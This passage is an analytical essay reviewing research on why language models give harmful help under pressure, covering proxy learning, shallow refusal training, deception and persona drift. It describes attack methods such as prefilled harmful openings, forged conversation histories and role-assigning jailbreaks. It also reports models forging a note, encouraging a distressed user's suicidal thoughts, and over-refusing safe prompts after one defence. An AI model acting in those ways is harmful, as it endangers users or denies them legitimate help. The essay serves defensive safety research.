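The LessWrong post *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* offers a more specific diagnosis. It disputes the optimistic view that capable models will pick up human values more or less automatically because those values are all over their training text. If that were true of any value, the post argues, it should be true of the rule against helping people cause obvious, serious harm. The rule is simple and common in the training text, and no one ever rewarded a model for breaking it by, for example, giving out a nerve agent recipe. Developers also reinforce the rule heavily and have strong commercial reasons to make it stick.

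Models still break the rule when a request takes an unfamiliar form, even one that wouldn't mislead a human who understood the rule. After each patch, someone finds a new form that works. The post concludes that training taught the models narrow proxies, features that happened to accompany harmful requests in the training data, and that these produce correct refusals only for familiar kinds of request. The post calls this inner misalignment, because the developers rewarded the right behaviour but the model learned something other than the intended rule.

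There is good evidence that refusal training teaches proxies, such as the finding that refusal depends partly on a request's grammatical form. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) attributes such failures to a mismatch between the data used for general training and for safety training. General abilities come from vast amounts of text and carry over widely, while safety training uses far less data and tends to overfit its patterns. The paper reports that attack techniques a model resists separately can succeed in combination.

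Davies's figures also support this view. Testers needed about 5 hours to get help with biological misuse and 10 minutes to get other harmful content. This thirtyfold gap looks more like the result of effort applied subject by subject than of a general rule against helping people do harm, though a model that had learned such a rule might also guard more closely against the worst harms. The extra resistance may also come from filters that developers use only for biology. Davies found that a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). If models absorbed the rule as they became more capable, we would expect a stronger relationship.

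The post has weaker support for its claim that patching has failed to teach the rule. Patching has at least made some systems resist a very wide range of recombined attacks, which is more than a list of memorised tricks would achieve. Filters may account for much of this resistance, so it doesn't prove that any model has learned the rule. Still, given this resistance, we can't conclude that models have failed to learn the rule just because people keep finding new jailbreaks.

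The post's reply to one objection is also in tension with its view that the model lacks the values. The objection is that jailbreaks may show only that models are easy to confuse, like an image classifier that mistakes a doctored photo of a panda for a gibbon. The post answers that models seem to know the rule and break it anyway, though some readers replied that the user has often deceived the model, which would leave its values intact. If the post is right, its best evidence for a missing value is equally good evidence for shallow instability, in which the model recognises harm but fails to act on it.

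We could tell the two explanations apart by checking whether a repair for one kind of pressure also works for others. Narrow proxies should need replacing one at a time, while mending a single connection should help with many kinds of pressure at once. The post says that even a complete fix would be only weak evidence that alignment is easy, because success after years of trial and error is different from getting it right by default. That seems fair about the difficulty of alignment, but the fix would be no less informative about the fault.

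### Dispositions that clash

Millière's explanation starts from the fact that developers train models to follow several norms at once, usually helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and that sometimes no reply can satisfy them all. The pupil's request is a small example, since helping him means deceiving his school. In *Jailbroken*, Alexander Wei and colleagues (2023) had already named "competing objectives" as one of two basic ways safety training fails, along with the mismatch in training data. They noted that training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions, which attackers can exploit. The models they tested are long obsolete, but the distinction is still in use.

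Millière also offers a theory of what is missing. He borrows the philosopher W. D. Ross's distinction between what one ought to do *prima facie*, going by a single consideration, and what one ought to do all things considered. For example, you ought to keep a promise, and you ought to prevent a serious accident. When you can't do both, you work out which matters more in the circumstances, and you break the promise to prevent the accident. Millière thinks people can do this because they can use slow, reflective thinking to notice a conflict and override their first intuitive response.

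Millière argues that preference training gives a model only the intuitive responses. It instils dispositions to help and to avoid harm, and when a prompt triggers both, the model doesn't weigh them against each other; its reply follows whichever one the wording triggers more strongly. This fits the pupil's conversation fairly well. His complaint about slow service is no reason to forge a note, but it makes helpfulness more prominent in the text, and on Millière's account that can be enough to make the model comply.

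If the model follows whichever norm is most prominent, mentioning the harm should also bring refusal back, and another round of complaints should remove it again, as deep instability predicts.

Developers now train models to handle such conflicts. OpenAI's reward for GPT-5, for instance, gives harmful replies no credit for being helpful. The reward therefore ranks the norms, but a model might still learn that ranking only for the kinds of conflict it saw in training. Millière sees promise in teaching models to reason about safety rules before they reply, although he found that DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, could raise a safety concern and then comply anyway.

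My main doubt concerns how Millière treats people and models that fail in the same way.

 

Millière says that people who fall for a con failed to engage their capacity to deliberate, perhaps because of stress or time pressure, whereas models that fall for one have no such capacity. The failure alone can't justify explaining the two cases differently. He also argues that people resist far more often, that they learn from experience, and that highly trained officials are remarkably hard to manipulate. These are reasonable grounds, but they make the difference one of frequency, and the most resistant models now yield to 0.3% of messages in a contest designed to break them.

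### How people respond to stepwise pressure

Millière finds it hard to imagine a person falling for the tricks that work on chatbots. Intuitions like this have often been wrong. Before publishing his 1963 study of obedience, the psychologist Stanley Milgram described the experiment to 14 psychology students at Yale and asked how many people would obey to the end. Their average guess was about 1%.

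The participants were 40 men who believed they were helping with research on memory. The experimenter told them to give a "learner" in the next room an electric shock each time he made a mistake, starting at 15 volts and increasing by 15 volts each time, up to 450. The shocks were fake and the learner was an accomplice. If a man hesitated, the experimenter used up to four set phrases to tell him to continue. Nobody stopped before 300 volts, when the learner pounded on the wall, and 26 of the 40 men (65%) went on to 450.

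Many of these men sweated, trembled and stuttered as they did it. This suggests that they minded hurting the learner and gave in anyway, although later critics have questioned how many believed the shocks were real. If so, people may hold a value and still yield to stepwise pressure because another consideration, here the wish to cooperate with a scientist, outweighs it. A model's giving in therefore doesn't by itself prove that it never cared. Millière can accept this, since he thinks deliberation often fails under stress.

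Milgram's experiment is an imperfect match for erosion because the demand on the men grew at every step, while in erosion the request stays the same. The closest parallel is the experimenter's set phrases. When a man objected, the experimenter gave no new argument and only told him that he must go on, and the man often did.

The foot-in-the-door effect is a weaker parallel. In 1966 the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to let a team of men spend two hours going through their cupboards and listing the products inside. Only 22% of those who had not been contacted before agreed, compared with 53% of those who had answered a few questions about soap three days earlier. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who agree to something small come to see themselves as the sort of person who does such things.

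This resembles conversations that escalate from innocent requests to harmful ones, in which the model's earlier help becomes part of the text it continues. But it doesn't explain the pupil's case, because his chatbot began by refusing twice. If small commitments shape later ones, those two refusals should have made a third more likely.

The human comparison is also limited because we have more than their behaviour at the switches as evidence that Milgram's men held a value. We also have their visible distress and the rest of their lives. For a chatbot, the corresponding evidence has to come from its behaviour in other situations or from its internal activity.

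### Inferring a user's values

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models pick up deep values or only shallow preferences, which sounds like the missing evidence. It first presents the two as correlated, then breaks the correlation.

A model first reads a series of choices by an imaginary user. The user might always prefer an AI assistant that avoids harm and writes formally to one that promotes justice and writes informally. Nothing in these examples reveals whether the user cares about the harm or the formality. The model then has to predict a new choice in which the pairing is reversed, between a harm-avoiding assistant that writes informally and a justice-promoting one that writes formally. Picking the first counts as generalising the deep value, and the score is the share of such picks:

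deep value generalisation rate = predictions that follow the value / all predictions

The values came from Ross's list of moral duties and from a standard psychological theory of basic values. Human raters helped select the shallow preferences to make sure people saw them as shallow and roughly neutral. Each model answered up to 12,000 questions after seeing 5, 20 or 40 examples of the user's choices.

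The nine models averaged 0.30, and all scored below the 0.50 expected from guessing. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones, and extra examples made almost no difference. Explicitly telling the models to follow the deeper value raised the average only to 0.33. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25, apparently because they kept mentioning the surface features in their reasoning.

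A score of 0.30 means that the models consistently followed style rather than being confused. It isn't clear that they were wrong, because the examples fit both explanations equally well, and Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that predicting from the value isn't always reasonable. Human participants predicted 91% of choices in line with the value, but the researchers had first told them which value the user held, so we don't know how people would do without that help. Models also did well when told which values the options expressed, so their difficulty seems to be noticing a value that nobody has named.

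More importantly, the benchmark measures how well a model infers *someone else's* values. Suppose the pupil has always chosen patient tutors who happened to use coloured pens. A chatbot that recommends an impatient tutor with coloured pens has misread him, but that mistake is no evidence of whether it would forge his mother's signature. Nor does a high score show good values, since a skilled con artist is excellent at working out what other people care about and would score close to 1.

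The result is still relevant to the idea that training teaches proxies. If models prefer surface explanations whenever surface and value coincide, refusal training might teach them to recognise how harmful requests look, since those requests often look alike. Ashkinaze and colleagues offer their results as a hint about such built-in preferences. However, their models learned from examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights, and the paper does not establish whether training would produce the same preference or could correct it. The newest of the nine models, those in the GPT-4.1 family, also date from April 2025. The finding about grammatical form is more direct evidence, because in that case training itself taught the proxy.

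## The view that refusal training is only a thin layer

If refusal depends partly on a request's grammatical form, training may have taught models to respond to the wrong features of requests. Qi and colleagues examined the replies instead, and argued that safety training mainly changes their first few words.

Refusals start alike. When the researchers gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model from Meta, 96.1% of its replies opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Google's Gemma-7B opened 96.7% of its replies with "I am unable". Starting a reply this way greatly reduces harmful answers, even in models without safety training. The base version of Llama-2 gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when the researchers supplied the words "I apologize, but I cannot" and let it finish the reply. For Gemma's base version, the figure fell from 85.4% to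 1.0%. A model can learn from ordinary text that people who apologise and say they can't do something rarely go on to do it.

So developers could make a model look safe by teaching it little more than how to begin. To find out whether training had done this, Qi and colleagues compared each trained model with its base version, one token at a time. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence. At position *k* in a reply it is

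D_k = Σ P_trained(v) × ln[P_trained(v) / P_base(v)]

where the sum runs over every possible next token *v*. If the two models give every token the same probability, D_k is zero. It grows as the trained model favours tokens that the base model considers unlikely. As an illustration, suppose a reply can open in only two ways, by refusing or by complying. If the base model refuses 10% of the time and the trained model 99%, the divergence is about 2.2.

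The researchers measured this divergence on harmful answers written by a jailbroken model. The divergence at position *k* therefore shows how differently the two models would continue a harmful answer that is already *k* − 1 tokens long. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that, so once a harmful answer was under way, the trained model continued it much as the base model would have.

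Neither main stage of post-training gives a model much incentive to learn more than an opening refusal. Human writers would not naturally produce a sample reply for supervised fine-tuning that gives half a harmful answer and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never writes a harmful beginning, so the scorer has little to penalise.

### Openings and continuations

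We can split the chance of a harmful reply, given the conversation so far (*c*), into two parts:

P(harm | c) = P(compliant opening | c) × P(harmful continuation | compliant opening, c)

The numbers below are invented to illustrate how the parts combine.

| | Compliant opening | Harmful continuation | Harmful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1% | 95% | about 1% |
| Request under pressure | 50% | 95% | 48% |
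| Same pressure, after deeper training | 50% | 20% | 10% |

On a test made of plain requests, this model would score 99% safe, and the 95% would go unmeasured. Pressure makes harmful replies about fifty times as common without changing what the model does after a compliant opening. The pupil's complaint about slow service might just have made "Here's your note" a more natural way to start a reply, and the chatbot's attitude to forgery need not have changed.

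The last row shows why deeper training is attractive and why it may not be enough. A 10% chance of harm per reply is far better than 48%, but a user who gets six independent replies at the lower rate still has a 47% chance of at least one harmful answer. Unless deeper training brings the chance per reply close to zero, it mostly delays a persistent user.

For simplicity, the example also assumes that a reply opening with a refusal stays safe and that pressure doesn't change the second number, although a long conversation could raise that number too.

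### Making the layer deeper

Qi and colleagues tried to lower the second number with what they called safety recovery examples. They took 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time they trained the model to refuse from the start, as usual, and half the time to refuse after up to the first 100 tokens of the harmful answer. Text that switches this way is barely coherent, so ordinary training data contains nothing like it. They also mixed in harmless requests paired with the model's original answers, to keep the model helpful.

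They then tested the model by starting its replies with the first 5 to 40 tokens of a harmful answer. The original Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful text in 42% to 57% of cases, and the retrained one in 3% to 5%. Success rates for two other kinds of attack fell by at least half, and the model's score on a test of general helpfulness barely changed. Easy fixes like this encourage optimists such as Pressman.

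Llama-2 is long obsolete, but the weakness persists in later models. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, found that three newer models completed a harmful answer 86% to 96% of the time once someone else had begun it. Llama-3.1-8B's divergence from its base model fell from about 1.8 to about 0.5 within the first twenty tokens of a reply.

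Bach and colleagues trace this to the gradient, the adjustment to the model's weights that comes from each training token. Early tokens influence every later prediction in the reply, so the weights behind them are adjusted from many positions. Later tokens contribute only to their own predictions, and Bach and colleagues argue that the signal from these tokens also weakens as it passes through a longer context. The trained model therefore keeps many of the base model's preferences in the later part of a reply.

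*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* offers a different explanation, that a model learns little from the later tokens of a refusal. In standard training, the push towards the correct token is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives it. A base model can't foresee that a reply will be a refusal, but after the first few tokens it predicts the rest well. In the paper's tests, two Llama base models became much more confident after the first few tokens, whether they were continuing a refusal or a harmful answer.

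The two explanations suggest different remedies. If the signal fades with distance, developers could give later tokens more weight. If the model can learn little from those tokens, extra weight will achieve little, and the training data needs to include refusals in places where the model assigns them low probability. Recovery examples do this, so the success of just 256 of them fits the second explanation rather better.

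Bach and colleagues' main evidence for incomplete training is a count of "base-favoured" tokens, which the base model gives a higher probability than the trained model does. About 35 remained late in replies to harmful requests, compared with 25 for harmless ones. Most were punctuation and formatting. But probabilities must add up to one, so when training makes some tokens more likely it makes others less likely, and those become base-favoured by definition. The count was highest at the start of the reply, where training had changed the most. The study also compared the base version of Llama-3.1 with the chat version of Llama-3, so part of the difference may come from the Llama version rather than the training.

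Their repair is more convincing than their diagnosis. They trained each model to imitate an exaggerated version of itself, whose raw scores for each token were

teacher = 1.2 × trained − 0.2 × base

and added a penalty on the 100 tokens that the base model favoured most strongly. The table gives the share of harmful answers that each model completed after someone else had begun them.

| Model | Before repair | After repair |
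|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |

Bach and colleagues also tried the older method, recovery examples, but only on Llama-2, where it did almost as well, at 0.8%. A repair can fall far short, as it did on Qwen-2.5. Using that model's 44% instead of the illustration's 20% would raise the chance of a harmful reply under pressure from 10% to 22%.

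Before the repair, Qwen-3 discussed safety in 145 of 384 replies but still gave a harmful answer in 136 of those, usually raising the concern after the harmful text. After the repair, it discussed safety in 231 replies, of which 196 were safe. The original model could evidently produce the relevant considerations but seldom acted on them, as we would expect if the instability were shallow.

### Training in stages

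The order of the training examples also affects how deep safety training goes. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (May 2026), Kumar, Smith and Yadav started with three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters from which others had removed the safety training. They taught these models to prefer safe replies to unsafe ones, working from easy pairs to hard ones. A pair counted as easy if the model's own answer before this training was already closer in meaning to the safe reply. Preference training normally measures every change against the starting model, which keeps the new model close to it. Kumar and colleagues divided training into three stages and updated the reference model after each one.

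For each token y_t of an unsafe reply, they measured how far training had pushed its probability down:

δ_t = ln P_before(y_t) − ln P_after(y_t)

Over the first 128 tokens, the total suppression was about three times as large with staged training as with the same pairs in random order. The effect also reached deep into the reply. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average suppression rose from 3.3 with conventional training to 9.0 with staged training. Conventional training had made a typical unsafe token there about 27 times less likely, and staged training made it about 8,100 times less likely.

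The figure of 27 is a reason not to take "thin" too literally, because conventional training clearly had some effect well beyond the opening. But suppressing the words of one unsafe answer leaves other unsafe words available. When the researchers began the harmful answer for the model, the attack succeeded on average 45% of the time after conventional training and 23% after staged training, which had suppressed the unsafe words three times as much.

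Staged training helped most with subjects that the training data barely covered. Malware and cyberattacks made up 2.1% of the training requests, and the rate of harmful answers on those subjects fell from 24.2% to 3.8%. This counts against the idea that developers must teach refusal one subject at a time.

Training a model to reason about safety may also produce a thicker layer. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports that its reasoning-based method keeps divergence from the base model high throughout replies to harmful requests and low for ordinary ones. But divergence measures any change, including a new style of reasoning, so the result shows that training changed the later tokens but doesn't show that it made them safe. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* finds that a reply can turn harmful even after a long and proper refusal, and concludes that depth alone is the wrong target.

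It is still unclear what lies beneath the layer. The base models in these experiments continued refusals about as readily as harmful answers, which suggests that they tend to continue whatever has been started rather than prefer either. This fits Leech's view that the values were never there. But a few hundred examples were enough to make a trained model abandon a harmful answer midway, which would be surprising if it had no usable understanding of what made the answer harmful.

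### From one reply to a whole conversation

All of this concerns a single reply, whereas erosion happens over several replies. To connect the two, we have to assume that earlier concessions in a conversation act like a compliant opening. *ShallowDefend* claims that multi-turn attacks succeed this way, by steering the conversation until a compliant opening is the natural way to start the next reply.

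The idea is plausible, since a model continues from its own earlier replies as well as from the current one. But the start of a reply, unlike the middle of a sentence, comes right after special marker tokens that chat software inserts, and refusal training has always taken place at that point. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found that these markers carry much of the model's tendency to refuse. Each turn may therefore give the model another chance to refuse.

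In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested the connection fairly directly. They put 50 ambiguous cybersecurity questions from a public forum to eight current models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model received each question on its own, then after a forged history that showed it accepting the same request twice, and then after one that showed it refusing twice.

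| What came before the question | Full compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.3% |
| Two forged acceptances | 81.0% |
| Two forged refusals | 57.8% |

Forged acceptances raised compliance by only about six points, and the size of this effect varied when the researchers repeated the test. Forged refusals lowered compliance by three times as much. Part of the difference arises because the models already complied in 301 of 400 cases, which left only 99 where forged acceptances could raise compliance. The net gain was 23 cases, or 23% of those 99. Forged refusals reduced the 301 by the same share.

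In a smaller control experiment, compliance was 42% after forged refusals, 68% after forged acceptances of an unrelated task and 77% after forged acceptances of the same task. Most of the gap between 42% and 77% therefore has little to do with the model continuing a particular harmful answer. Either a history of cooperation encourages further cooperation in general or, just as likely, most of the gap arose because the forged refusals discouraged it.

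The models usually answered these questions anyway, so the experiment doesn't show how concessions affect requests that a model firmly refuses. Even so, the six-point rise is far smaller than the one Qi and colleagues found within a single reply, where supplying five tokens raised Llama-2's rate of harmful answers from almost zero to 42%.

More natural conversation histories can have the opposite effect. When Yang and colleagues preceded the request with a dialogue that broke the task into steps, compliance fell from 74.2% to 57.2%. Over half of the replies that switched from compliance to refusal mentioned the earlier conversation, compared with 5% of those that continued to comply. The steps may have made the purpose of the request clearer.

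Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, found something similar with requests for negative opinions about types of institution. Having the models first answer one harmless factual question made all nine less likely to grant the request, by an average of 18 points. Compliance should have risen if any cooperative reply worked like a compliant opening.

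Jordan's main experiment had each model refuse an extreme version of the request before it received the milder one. Claude Opus 5 then granted the milder request 65.8% of the time, up from 29.3% when asked directly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. The same kind of conversation history can therefore push models from different developers in opposite directions, which is hard to explain by a general tendency to continue whatever came before. The increase for Claude isn't erosion as defined here, because the second request was milder than the first.

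A more basic difficulty, which also limited the comparison with the foot-in-the-door effect, is that concessions may help explain why lapses last, but something else has to start them. The pupil's chatbot had conceded nothing before it wrote the note. In the four pairings where Salmani and Lewis recorded only safe first replies, an earlier lapse can't have caused the first one either. The user's messages may make a compliant opening more natural on their own, or an apologetic refusal may already count as a small concession. None of these experiments separates those possibilities.

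### Does depth within a reply protect a conversation?

Qi and colleagues say that safety depth may have several dimensions, such as whether a model stays safe after further training. Their results show that a model can do well on one dimension and poorly on another. The model with recovery training rarely completed a harmful answer that someone else had begun, but it remained vulnerable when they retrained it on harmful examples. Resistance to pressure across a conversation could be another dimension.

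Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) reported more encouraging results in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*. They combined recovery examples with a penalty on harmful answers, and in a second version gave extra weight to the words most important to a refusal. Both versions used single-turn training data, and they report better resistance to both single-turn and multi-turn attacks.

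*TRACE* tested both versions again in October 2026. The figures below are average success rates over its seven multi-turn attacks.

| Model | Original | Zhao and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues, weighted | *TRACE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 62% | 60% | 53% | 27% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% | 61% | 59% | 27% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 56% | 54% | 50% | 27% |

(*TRACE* lists identical multi-turn scores for the original Llama-3.1-8B and for a much larger Qwen model, which must be a copying error in one of the two. The other rows tell the same story.)

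Training models to refuse midway through a reply thus gave little protection in conversations. But the main results don't include a test where the harmful answer has already begun, so we can't tell whether the retrained models had learned to refuse midway. On Llama-3.1-8B, they did worse than the original model against one of the two single-turn attacks. The researchers also tuned their own method on Llama-3.1-8B, which may have given that method an advantage.

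*TRACE* shows that single-turn training can protect multi-turn conversations, though perhaps not by making refusals deeper. One main part of its method lowers the probability of likely harmful words at selected points in an answer. The other strengthens refusals by crediting early words for the refusal they lead to. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the first part raised the average attack success rate from 27% to 35%, while removing the second raised it to 50%. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from making compliant openings rarer, and less from stopping harmful answers that had already begun. The stronger refusals also spread to harmless requests. The retrained Llama declined 17% of safe prompts that looked dangerous, up from 5%.

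## The view that the model is deceived or has left its usual persona

According to both Leech's argument and the thin-layer view, models stop refusing because training left something out. But a model with the right values might still give harmful help because a user has misled it about what he wants or why. Or the conversation may have shifted the model from its usual role as the assistant to another character with different values.

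### A decent assistant with false information

One commenter on the LessWrong post about inner misalignment argued that many jailbreaks deceive the assistant by describing unusual circumstances in which helping would be kind, or would at least do no further harm. If the circumstances were real, helping would be the right decision. The assistant can't check the story and believes it, so in the commenter's view it is gullible, but its values are fine. Another commenter compared such a model to the hero of *Ender's Game*, a boy who destroys an alien planet in what he believes is a simulation.

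The first commenter counts these jailbreaks as evidence that models have absorbed some morality, since a moral excuse shouldn't work on a system unaffected by morality. But a pure text predictor might respond to excuses too, because people in ordinary writing usually help after hearing a good reason.

The post had already responded to this view by arguing that models seem to know the rule and break it anyway. Someone who is talked into a murder, knowing it is murder, can't claim he was tricked. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) found that models answering questions about first-person video often recognised a harm and still assisted. Some jailbreaks are strings of gibberish, which contain no story for a model to believe. The commenter also concedes that rewording a carefully tuned jailbreak tends to weaken it considerably, whereas a convincing lie should still work when paraphrased.

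Deception best explains a lapse when the harm depends on facts that only the user knows. The pupil could have falsely claimed that his mother was dictating the note, but he never disputed that the note would deceive the school, so he did not deceive the chatbot. The simulated users in Salmani and Lewis's study may have invented reasons as they went along, in which case deception could explain some of those lapses.

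Gullibility is also only a partial excuse. We expect a pharmacist who cares about patients to ask questions when a stranger has a convenient story about needing morphine. A model that accepts every such story may have poor judgment, or it may not care enough about the harm to be suspicious, and we can't tell which from a single lapse.

A model can come to treat false claims as true during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, used basic yes-or-no questions to train a classifier that separates true answers from false ones by the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. They then replayed a published conversation in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. The classifier's readings reversed on questions about that topic, such as whether the model has subjective experiences, but held roughly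 steady on basic science. A user may therefore be able to get a model to treat false claims about his reasons for asking as true, but probably not the claim that nerve agents are harmless.

The same study gives some evidence that the model is playing a part. A science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect than a conversation. When a script had two AI systems argue over whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth, which they would not do if the model had simply been deceived.

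### The assistant as one character among many

A persona is a character that a model can voice. Base models learn to continue text by all sorts of people, real and invented. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a base model to an author who must work out what each character would say. Post-training then makes one character, the helpful assistant, the default. On this view, we can sensibly discuss the assistant's values even if it makes no sense to discuss the model's, just as a novelist can write a cruel character without being cruel.

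This explains emergent misalignment, a surprising result in which models trained to write insecure code also began to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues reason that someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in general, so the training made the models more likely to take on a malicious character in other situations too.

The commenter who defended the assistant as gullible explains other jailbreaks, including slow escalation over many turns, as a change of persona. In those cases, the commenter says, the assistant is still well-meaning but is no longer the one answering. On this view, asking whether the model itself is aligned is like asking whether the human race is left-handed, because the answer varies from one persona to another.

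This account could easily become an empty excuse. If every harmful reply is attributed to another character, the assistant can never fail. Its proponents need a way to tell which character is speaking that doesn't depend on whether the reply was harmful.

### Locating the assistant inside a model

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, January 2026) studied three models whose internal activity anyone can inspect: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

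They began with 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. For each role they wrote five sets of instructions and asked the model 240 questions under each, which gave 1,200 answers. Another model judged whether each answer was in character. The researchers then averaged the internal activity across the in-character answers, usually from a middle layer, to get one vector per role. (Some roles got two, because the researchers kept fully and partly played versions apart.)

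Next they looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, captured 70% of the variation. The most important one was nearly the same in all three models. It had bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators and consultants at the other, and the models' ordinary replies fell close to the consultants. This suggested a simple definition of the Assistant Axis:

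v = average activity as the default assistant − average activity across fully played roles

If *h* is the model's activity during a reply, the dot product *h* · *v* measures how assistant-like the reply is. This method doesn't use the harmfulness of replies, so the persona account can make falsifiable predictions.

Moving a model along the axis also changes what it writes. When Lu and colleagues pushed Qwen's activity away from the assistant end and told it to act as an economist, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Without the push, it had said it was a language model from Alibaba. Base models pushed towards the assistant end more often described themselves as therapists or consultants, so the assistant seems to draw on human characters that were there before post-training.

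### Which conversations cause drift

To see when models leave the assistant end, the researchers had other language models play users in four kinds of conversation, with 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for each kind. The models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI minds. This happened in all three models and with three different simulated users. Emotional disclosures and demands to describe inner experience were especially likely to cause drift, while technical questions and practical how-to requests kept the models near the assistant end.

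A competing explanation for drift in general is that a model's initial instructions carry less weight as more text accumulates after them. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews evidence for this effect, which may well occur in products that use such instructions to give the model a character. But Lu and colleagues gave the drifting models no instructions at all, so the effect can't explain the drift they observed.

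Drift also seems to be less cumulative than the term implies. The content of the user's latest message predicted the position of the next reply fairly well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77) but predicted little of the change from the previous reply (R² of 0.10). Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mainly on what the user has just said. A therapy conversation may stay far from the assistant end largely because the user keeps talking about feelings.

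A model does carry information from one reply to the next, because it stores intermediate results for each token as it reads and consults them later. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) took a conversation in which Qwen had come to claim that it was conscious. They left the text unchanged but shifted the stored results for the model's own earlier replies towards the assistant persona. When asked ten times who it was, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the edited one always called itself a language model. This small experiment used a single conversation, but it shows how an earlier change of character could affect later replies.

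None of this explains the pupil's forged note very well. He asked for a short piece of writing and said nothing about feelings or AI minds. Lu and colleagues found that asking for a particular author's voice can cause drift, and he asked for his mother's. But the chatbot refused when he first asked for it, so the choice of voice doesn't easily explain why it later agreed.

The decline that Salmani and Lewis measured doesn't fit easily either. Their simulated users' messages generally became milder while the replies kept getting worse. If the model's position on the axis depends mostly on the latest message, we might expect milder messages to return it to its usual persona. The results could still be consistent, because a message can be mild without being a technical question, and nobody has measured where those conversations fall on the axis.

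### From drift to harm

Lu and colleagues tested the link with harm by combining 275 role instructions with 10 harmless questions, which gave 2,750 opening exchanges at different distances from the assistant end. They followed every exchange with each of 440 harmful questions. The further the opening reply was from the assistant end, the more often the next reply was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The squared correlations mean that position accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation.

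Much of the remaining variation in harm depends on which character the model adopts. A model playing a demon gives more harmful answers than one playing an angel, though both roles are about equally far from the assistant. Replies at the assistant end were very rarely harmful. However, the researchers assigned these roles, so the test doesn't show that a model that drifts during an emotional conversation becomes equally dangerous.

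They then tried to prevent drift with a method they call activation capping. If we scale *v* to length 1, the rule is

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

where τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose τ is 5. A reply at 7 stays as it is, and a reply at 3 moves up to 5. The researchers set τ near the position of a typical assistant reply and applied the rule to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

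They tested capping on jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful role. Without capping, these jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the same harmful questions were asked without a jailbreak. Capping a single direction cut harmful replies from Qwen and Llama by nearly 60% without lowering their performance on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. However, the researchers chose the settings that did best on these same tests.

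A 60% cut from those starting rates would still leave about 26% to 35% of attempts succeeding. Either the axis misses part of the assistant persona, or the model sometimes gives harmful help while still in that persona. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the first is possible, since a persona may not correspond to a single linear direction. If the second is true, the persona account explains only some of the failures, even among jailbreaks designed to change the persona.

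The account better explains conversations that go wrong without any attack. In one, Llama claimed a special bond with a distressed simulated user and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. When the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping, Llama recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. The original failure resembles the one OpenAI described in ChatGPT's long conversations with people in distress.

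Ordinary questions can also return a model to its assistant persona. One jailbreak gave Qwen the role of a dishonest information broker, and Qwen answered several unethical requests. After the user asked for enough plain explanations, its internal activity returned to the range typical of the assistant persona. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns, even though the earlier pressure and its own concessions were still in the context.

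### Doubts about the persona account

Later work suggests that Lu and colleagues' coding conversations may have been too short to show drift. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models at various points in a real coding session of 1,242 turns. Drift was common, but its size differed greatly between models and didn't depend much on model family. It often appeared early and then persisted instead of growing steadily. However, these tests mostly measured whether the model still sounded like an assistant, and a model can become terse or informal without becoming less safe.

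A helpful assistant could also fail in therapy-like conversations by being too agreeable, without leaving its usual persona. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) found that harm on one companion platform came mostly from care and curiosity. The companion was seldom hostile, but it mirrored users' feelings so supportively that it made harmful beliefs seem normal. Lu and colleagues' capping results are evidence against this as a full explanation of their own cases, since moving the model's activity back towards the assistant persona improved the replies.

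A persona's manner does not reliably indicate how safe it is. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) reports that a kindly persona could be among the safest or the least safe, depending on how researchers induced it.

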